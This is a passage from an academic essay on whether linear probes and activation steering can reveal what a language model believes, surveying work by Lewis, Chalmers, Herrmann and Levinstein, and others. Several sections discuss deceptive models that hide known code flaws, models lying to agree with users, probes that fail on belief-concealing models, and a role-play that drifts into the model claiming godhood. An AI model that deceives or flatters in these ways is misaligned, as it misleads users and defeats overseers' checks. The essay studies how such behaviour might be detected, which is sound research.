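Access to a model's activations gives us far more evidence, but it doesn't tell us how to interpret that evidence. Geiger and colleagues note that many authors have argued that even unlimited access to a working brain would leave us far from understanding thought. A complete record of a network's activations fits all the coherent rival interpretations, so we need a further principle to choose among them.

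### Reading a brain and interpreting a person

People attributed beliefs to one another long before anyone could measure brain activity. The parity reply therefore supports interpreting a whole system from its behavior. Someone who uses a probe also claims that a particular direction in the activations encodes the belief.

The right human comparison for that claim is a brain scan. Herrmann and Levinstein compare a probe to a method that infers, from a scan alone, whether someone believes a claim she is thinking about. Suppose a laboratory offered such a scan, and its only evidence was that the readings for each claim and its negation summed to 1. Even if all belief is underdetermined, we would ask the laboratory to compare the readings with what people do, and with what they say when they have no reason to lie, before accepting the readings. If we treat machines and people alike, we should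 test a probe the same way.

However, there is no good reason to exclude activations from the evidence. On Lewis's account, they are among the facts the interpreter starts from, and they can help decide between interpretations that fit the behaviour equally well. For example, the model that says some code has no flaws may be deceptive or may not know about the flaws. If a direction matches the model's answers whenever it has no incentive to deceive, and moving activations along it changes how the model repairs code, then a reading of "flawed" here favours deception. The reading is evidence because it fits into an interpretation of the model's goals and behaviour, and its coherence contributes only a little to that interpretation.

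Philosophers have begun to debate what such an interpretation of language models would find. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) discusses the behavioural view of belief, which it calls interpretationism. It quotes the computer scientist John McCarthy, who wrote in 1979 that it is legitimate to ascribe beliefs to a machine if doing so expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* finds that models' behaviour in games suggests the kind of planning that belief and desire require, but that the evidence is not decisive.

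In *What are large language models doing?*, Frankish (2024) deliberately adopts the approach most favourable to language models and still concludes that they have only a limited range of mental states. DeVita objects to this approach, arguing that it produces coherent stories about models' behaviour but ascribes too many mental states to them. A successful consistency probe also gives us a coherent story, so this objection should worry its users too. None of these authors directly debates whether a probe could solve Lewis's problem.

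### Chalmers's proposal

Chalmers comes closest to joining the two projects. He proposes "propositional interpretability", which explains an AI system through its attitudes to propositions, such as beliefs, goals and credences. His version of Lewis's problem starts from computational facts about the system, such as its weights, activations, inputs and history, and from relevant facts about its environment. The long-term aim is a "thought log" that records the system's attitudes as they change. For a chess program, the log might list the goal of winning, a credence of 0.8 that moving the queen to a certain square will win, the goal of making that move, and then the move.

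Chalmers argues that finding which concepts are active isn't enough. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system may be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. The attitude matters too, because a system that believes a war has started is very different from one that wants a war to start.

Coherence does little to separate beliefs from goals. A planner might have settled, for every door in a building, whether it should be open or shut. If a probe gives 1 to every sentence that describes the plan and 0 to every sentence that conflicts with it, the numbers obey all the rules of probability. But they describe the building as the planner wants it, and may be wrong about the current position of every door. To tell whether the state is a belief or a goal, we would have to see what it does. If someone shuts a door that the planner wants open, a belief about the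 door should change, whereas a goal should lead the planner to open it again.

According to Chalmers, present probes test only propositions that a researcher has already thought of, so they can't reveal an unexpected thought. Consistency probes have the same limit. He describes a partial remedy by Feng and colleagues (2024), who trained probes to find names and countries in a model's activations, and another probe to detect which name goes with which country. Together, these probes can decode a proposition such as "Greg lives in Italy" without a separate probe for it.

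Chalmers also distinguishes a belief from an active judgement. A sleeping woman still believes that Paris is the capital of France, but she isn't thinking about it. He suggests that in a network, the weights would store lasting beliefs, while the activations would carry judgements. A probe that reads the activations for "Paris is the capital of France" therefore reads at most the judgement that this sentence prompts. If its readings change with the wording, the probe may be at fault, but the model may also make different judgements in different contexts. A researcher who wants the lasting belief has to look for what stays the same across many contexts.

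Activations may not determine what a judgement is about. Hilary Putnam argued that a person's word "water" refers to H₂O because H₂O fills the lakes around her. If someone with the same internal structure lived on a planet where a different liquid looked and tasted the same, she would be thinking about that liquid. A probe would give the same reading for both people. Chalmers replies that we can include the environment in the evidence, or settle for a description such as "the clear liquid around here", which is usually enough to explain what a system does.

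Chalmers avoids arguments about whether machines have minds by allowing for attitudes that don't require a mind. He says that even a thermostat plausibly represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has the goal of making it 70. This is a sensible way for researchers to proceed, but it only makes it easier to say that a model has some attitudes, not to find out which ones.

### When there may be no fact to find

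If coherence fails to settle what a model believes, it could be because we lack evidence or because there is no fact to settle. Nobody will ever know what George Mallory said last on Everest, but he did say something last, and with better records we could have known what it was. There may be no exact number of clouds that were over the mountain that day, because clouds merge and have no sharp edges, and better records would not change that.

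The formal results about coherence show that one kind of evidence leaves open several answers about what a model believes. Other evidence may let us choose among them. The results don't show that no evidence could ever do so, or that there is no fact about what the model believes. We would have to consider everything the model does and would do, and everything that happens inside it, to reach the first conclusion. The second would also require a theory of what belief is.

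Theories of belief differ on whether there is still a fact to discover when the evidence does not settle what a model believes. If a belief is an internal tag that the model attaches to a sentence, as Herrmann and Levinstein propose, there can be a fact about the tag even if all our tests miss it. If a belief is whatever the best interpretation ascribes, and two interpretations are equally good given all the facts, there is nothing further to discover. Quine accepted that outcome for translation, but Lewis resisted it for belief. He ended his 1974 paper by declaring his faith that if someone proved that all the known constraints allowed two perfect solutions that differed in substance, this would show only that we had not yet found all the constraints.

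The distinction affects what a researcher should do next. If a model has hidden its view of some code, further experiments may expose it. But we may already know everything relevant about the model that uses inverse-cube gravity to solve problems and rejects it when criticizing a text. In that case, a more accurate probe would not tell us which law the model really believes. It would be more informative to report which law it relies on for each task.

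Indeterminacy can also be partial. There may be no fact about whether a model's credence in rain is 0.70 or 0.72, even though every acceptable interpretation puts it above one half. We could then say that a model definitely believes whatever it believes on every acceptable interpretation. If coherence were the only constraint, every valuation would be acceptable, and the model would definitely believe only logical truths. We could say that it believes Canberra either is or isn't the capital of Australia, but we couldn't say which of the two it believes.

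## Whether accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use suffice together

Coherence leaves too many interpretations open, so one response is to require more than coherence. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for a "belief-like" representation in a language model:

- accuracy: its readings are mostly right on matters the model should know about;
- coherence: its readings fit together across logical combinations and rewordings;
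- uniformity: the same method of decoding works whatever the subject;
- use: the model relies on it, as one relies on a belief, to work out what to output.

A representation can meet each criterion to a greater or lesser degree. Herrmann and Levinstein think that the better it meets them, the more helpful it is to treat it as a belief.

### What each criterion rules out

Suppose a direction in the activations encodes how widely people believe a sentence. "Sugar makes children hyperactive" would get a high reading. Controlled trials have generally not found this effect, and a capable model has probably learned this, so the reading would differ from the model's credence.

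| Criterion | The popularity direction fails if | It passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The test includes popular myths, or facts few people know | The test includes only familiar facts |
| Coherence | Popular opinion contradicts itself | Popular opinion happens to be consistent |
| Uniformity | The model encodes popularity differently in different subjects | The model encodes popularity the same way everywhere |
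| Use | The model consults it only to predict what people will say | The model follows popular opinion in its own answers and advice |

Uniformity does little by itself to rule out a direction that tracks popular opinion, but it makes the accuracy test harder for that direction to pass. Popular opinion is often wrong about chemistry, and an experimenter who has to use one direction for every subject can't hide those errors by training a separate probe for chemistry. A direction that tracks scientific consensus would still pass.

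### How to test use

Accuracy, coherence and uniformity all concern a probe's readings, so they can't separate two features that always go together in the test data. To test use, an experimenter changes one feature and watches what the model does:

1. Find a direction. A common method is to average the activations for true sentences and subtract the average for false ones. The result, v, points from "false" towards "true".
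2. Choose a claim the model accepts and a task that depends on it.
3. While the model processes the claim, replace its activation h with h − αv, where α sets the strength of the push.
4. Compare the new output with what the model would do if it had changed its mind.
5. Repeat with a random direction of the same length, to see how much any push disturbs the model.

Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model advising someone who is going out in the rain and can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. The model would normally recommend the umbrella. If an experimenter pushes the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false", the model should recommend the newspaper, which gives some protection. Recommending the apple would suggest that the push had done general damage, because a model that had lost only its belief about umbrellas would still treat apples as useless against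 rain.

The same approach could distinguish the popularity direction from the direction for the model's own belief. An experimenter could tell a model that a friend thinks sugar makes children hyperactive, then ask it to plan a calm birthday party and to estimate how many parents would agree with the friend. Pushing the activations along the belief direction should change the menu, whereas pushing them along the popularity direction should change only the estimate.

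This works only if the two directions are close enough to perpendicular. If the cosine of the angle between them is 0.3, a push of 10 units along the popularity direction also moves the activation 3 units along the belief direction. The menu might then change even though the model never uses popularity when planning a party. Removing the part of the popularity direction that lies along the belief direction before pushing would solve this, but the experimenter would first have to find both directions.

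### What interventions have found

In 2023, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark ran an early intervention of this kind. They asked a model whether a statement was true or false and compared the probabilities of "True" and "False" before and after switching the activations from one side of a supposed truth direction to the other. Herrmann and Levinstein would count a systematic drop in performance as evidence that the model uses the direction to represent truth. However, the test measures only the model's answer, so a direction that just stored the word the model was about to say would also pass.

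In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025), Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad used a more careful control on 16 models and three datasets. They gave a model an unfinished sentence, such as "The city of Riga is in", and pushed the last activation one way or the other along a truth direction. They then measured the change in the log-probability of the right ending, "Latvia", and of a random ending of the same length. Suppose the two pushes change the log-probability of "Latvia" by 0.5 and −0.2, and that of the random ending by 0.3 and −0.1. The difference between the pushes is 0.7 for "Latvia" and 0.4 for the random ending, so 0.3 of the effect on "Latvia" is specific to the right answer.

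They divided this effect by the standard deviation of the variation it left unexplained. The average was 0.439 for the direction from their probe and 0.155 for a direction found by Marks and Tegmark's method. This measure ignores the sign of the effect, so it shows that pushing along a direction affects the right ending differently from a random one, but not that a push towards "true" makes the right ending more likely.

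*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) describes an experiment on Qwen2-7B with a direction for answer correctness, fitted to 200 questions and tested on 617 others. The strongest pushes each way along this direction gave results 9.1 percentage points apart. The difference was −0.8 points for a random direction and −0.3 points for one perpendicular to the learned direction, and neither was statistically significant.

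Control pushes sometimes change a model's answers too. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) pushed models away from a yes-or-no answer they had apparently settled on before writing out their reasoning. Pushes at right angles to the answer direction also flipped many answers, generally levelling off at about half. A model would flip about the same share if a strong push had reduced it to guessing. The important comparison is between the two kinds of push, and those along the answer direction were more effective.

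*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports that a probe predicted fairly well how settled an agent was on its next action (rank correlation 0.77). But pushing the same activations along a direction associated with an action produced that action in only 3.6% of cases, the same rate as a random push. The model may not use that direction, or the pushes may have been too weak or in the wrong place. The experimenters couldn't tell which, because they had no direction already known to steer this model.

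Yang and Jia's retraction experiments come closer to the umbrella test because they measured what a model does after it answers. Steering made the models retract more and also changed how they continued. On the questions about birthplace and profession, Llama stopped right after its answer 74% of the time without steering. Steering towards "incorrect" cut this to 0.2%, and steering towards "correct" raised it to 99%. We would expect a person to behave in much the same way, checking further when she doubts her answer and stopping when she is sure.

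### Why a changed answer may not be a changed belief

Herrmann and Levinstein point out that true beliefs help both an honest speaker and a liar, but the two use those beliefs differently. Suppose an honest model and a deceptive one both represent some code as flawed, and an experimenter changes both representations to "not flawed".

| Model | Answer before the push | Answer after the push |
|---|---|---|
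| Honest | The code is flawed | The code is fine |
| Deceptive | The code is fine | The code is flawed |

The same change of belief moves honest and deceptive answers in opposite directions. In an experiment with equal numbers of each, the average effect would be zero even if the belief guided every answer. To predict how an intervention will change an answer, we need to know what the model is trying to achieve, so experiments also face the problem of working out beliefs and desires together.

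There is some evidence of such reversals. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* reports that pushing activations along the same direction could have opposite effects on a model's behaviour at different points in a conversation. The experiment doesn't show whether the model was using one belief for different purposes or the direction had changed its meaning.

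A push can also change an answer without changing the belief, for instance by making the model more likely to say yes. Asking both "Is the code flawed?" and "Is the code sound?" would detect this, because a bias towards yes shifts both answers the same way, while a changed belief shifts them in opposite directions. A change in what the model will disclose is harder to rule out, because it would alter both answers consistently. To test for this, the experimenter could ask the model to repair the code without mentioning flaws. If the model now leaves the faulty line unchanged, the push has probably changed more than its answers.

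Herrmann and Levinstein contrast beliefs with grammar, where use is easy to test. If we switch a model's representation of "People" from plural to singular, the next word should change from "are" to "is". Beliefs have no such fixed effect, and in 2024 Herrmann and Levinstein knew of no comprehensive test of use across different tasks.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad trained separate probes to pick out true statements, false statements, and statements about invented things. They found that the "true" and "false" directions were far from opposite, though this may be partly because both of those probes also had to exclude the statements about invented things. A push away from "true" might therefore leave a model undecided about whether umbrellas are useful instead of convinced that they are useless, and an undecided model might reasonably still recommend one.

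### Whether one direction works everywhere

We most want to read a model's beliefs on subjects where we have no labels, and uniformity would let us extend a probe to those subjects. Herrmann and Levinstein reported weak evidence against uniformity. Marks and Tegmark had found that the direction of truth seemed to differ between affirmative and negated statements about cities.

Later work suggests that this depends on the layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. When tested on negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 almost always ranked false statements above true ones, with an AUROC near 0. Probes from the middle layers ranked them correctly.

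Poulis and colleagues explain the change by comparing two directions, one that reverses when a sentence contains "not" and one that doesn't. At layer 7, the reversing direction accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and the general one for about 10%. At layer 12, each accounted for about 33%, and in later layers the general direction accounted for more. In 2024, Lennart Bürger and colleagues studied only layer 12 and proposed that truth occupies two dimensions. The newer evidence suggests that they measured the model midway through its computation.

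A late enough layer can therefore be fairly uniform across negation, and Bao and colleagues also found that probes carried over to negations in some larger models. Probes can transfer poorly to harder tasks, however. One probe trained on statements that count how many of two cities are in a country had an AUROC of only 0.57 on statements about five cities, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on five-city statements. Asking the model whether a statement was correct also changed the directions, and for simple facts the new directions were almost perpendicular to the old ones. Poulis and colleagues did not analyse what the models answered, so a low score could mean that a model stores its verdict elsewhere or that it has no verdict.

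Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that general and specialized truth directions coexist. They trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B with five kinds of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others, but barely beat chance on lies the model told to agree with a user. A probe trained on all the data worked well on everything.

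This breadth also has a drawback for someone looking for beliefs. The fictional statements include "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor", which the probe should rate as true. We could say that the model believes this of the story, but the probe's reading doesn't include that qualification. If a probe gives the same reading for a fact about Mordor and a fact about France, whoever interprets the readings has to distinguish fiction from the real world.

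Uniformity and use also failed to coincide when Ying and colleagues pushed the activations of the smaller Llama 3.1 8B along these directions on 1,024 factual questions. On average, the specialized directions raised the log-probability of the right answer by 0.05 relative to a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. The general direction lowered it by 0.07. These effects are small, multiplying the odds of the right answer over the wrong one by about 1.05 and 0.93. One explanation they offer is that the general direction is a blend of specialized directions and the model uses only the specialized ones. Another is that the questions were all factual, whereas the general direction also reflected agreement with users.

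A direction can also change its meaning within a conversation. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* tested Gemma 3 with a script in which the model makes extravagant claims about chakras and finally calls itself a god. Afterwards, a factuality probe rated wrong answers about chakras above right ones, though it still worked on general science. The model's own accuracy on the chakra questions fell from 78% to 0%, so the probe was following the model's answers. This fits either a change of belief or a change of role. The researchers favour the second explanation, partly because the readings flipped back and forth when the model argued both sides of a question.

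### Can something other than a belief pass?

Failing one criterion can be enough to rule out a state as a belief. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) applies the four criteria to representations of emotion in language models and finds the strongest evidence for use. The accuracy criterion doesn't apply to emotions, because an emotion isn't correct about anything in the way a belief is. A state can therefore influence a model's output systematically without being a belief.

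The answer that an honest, well-informed model is about to give is a more serious rival. The state that stores this answer is accurate because the model is, and it is as coherent as the model's answers. The model could encode it the same way in every subject, and changing it changes what the model says. If we test use only by the model's verdict on a statement, this state meets all four criteria, even though it is an intention to say something, not a belief.

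Herrmann and Levinstein can answer that they require the model to use the state in a role appropriate for belief. Changing what a model is about to say about umbrellas shouldn't make it recommend a newspaper, because that recommendation depends on what umbrellas do. This seems right, but it means that use is the main criterion for telling beliefs from other states, and we can apply it only if we already have a fair idea of what beliefs do.

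Even a demanding test of use might not exclude the views of a character that the model always plays. Suppose a model always answers and acts as a knowledgeable assistant, and one state guides all of that assistant's advice, code and plans. The state then does everything we wanted a belief to do, and it isn't clear what further fact about the model would support saying that the assistant holds the belief but the model doesn't. If the model sometimes plays other characters, we can test whether the same state still influences its planning when it speaks as someone who disagrees.

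### Scattered beliefs

A model might represent its beliefs about drugs along one direction and those about cities along another, and use both sensibly. These beliefs would fail uniformity if the probe were simple. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that such a model would have beliefs in some sense, but not a single belief-like representation. They call uniformity a pragmatic requirement because it is meant to make the representation useful to us.

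They add that better methods could restore uniformity. If researchers learned that a model judges simple sentences in early layers and conjunctions in later ones, they could write one rule for which layer to read. But uniformity would then depend partly on what researchers know. An unchanged model could fail the requirement one year and pass it the next, and it would be odd to conclude that it had acquired beliefs. The rule would also have to be fairly simple, since a rule with a separate instruction for every sentence would make any activations count as uniform.

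On a behavioural view of belief, it hardly matters whether a model stores information in scattered places. Smolin and Wilder found "belief" a useful abstraction for predicting the behaviour of highly capable models in the settings they studied, without looking at activations. A failure of uniformity is therefore a poor reason to deny that the model has beliefs, though it is a good reason to distrust a probe on new subjects.

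The other criteria also mix theory with convenience. Use comes mainly from the theory that beliefs guide action. Coherence comes from theories of rational belief, but also from the wish for measurements that don't vary with the wording. Accuracy was chosen partly because it is easier to test than reasonableness. This mixture is sensible for a practical method, but it gives no guidance when the criteria conflict. For example, the general truth direction that Ying and colleagues found is more uniform than the specialized ones, but the specialized ones steer the model better. The proposal provides no way to decide which is more belief-like, since it includes no weights for the criteria and no threshold for passing.

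### What it could mean to certify a reading

The four criteria can't certify a probe if certifying it means proving that it reads the model's beliefs. A probe could pass any finite set of tests by tracking something else that behaves like a belief in all of them.

We certify other instruments without that kind of proof. A laboratory that certifies a thermometer from −10 to 50 degrees states only that it gave acceptable readings in that range under stated conditions. A certificate for a probe could likewise list the model, layer, subjects and kinds of conversation on which researchers tested it. It could also report how accurate and coherent the readings were, which decisions changed when researchers pushed activations along the probe's direction, and how much less they changed under a push in a random direction. A hospital might then reasonably rely on the probe for claims about drugs in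 ordinary consultations, but not when the model is playing a role.

The certificate would no longer hold if a developer trained the model further. Ying and colleagues trained probes on other kinds of truth, then tested whether they could detect lies told to please a user. The probes had an AUROC of 0.74 in the base version of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, but only 0.62 in the chat version. A certificate also would not cover beliefs that a model conceals unless researchers had tested the probe on models that conceal beliefs, and existing probes have done badly on such models.

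Coherence is modestly useful in such a scheme because a user can check whether the readings for related claims fit together even when nobody knows the right answers and accuracy can't be checked. If the probe gives 0.9 to "this drug is safe for children" and 0.8 to "this drug is dangerous for children", the user knows not to rely on it for that drug, even if the probe is certified.
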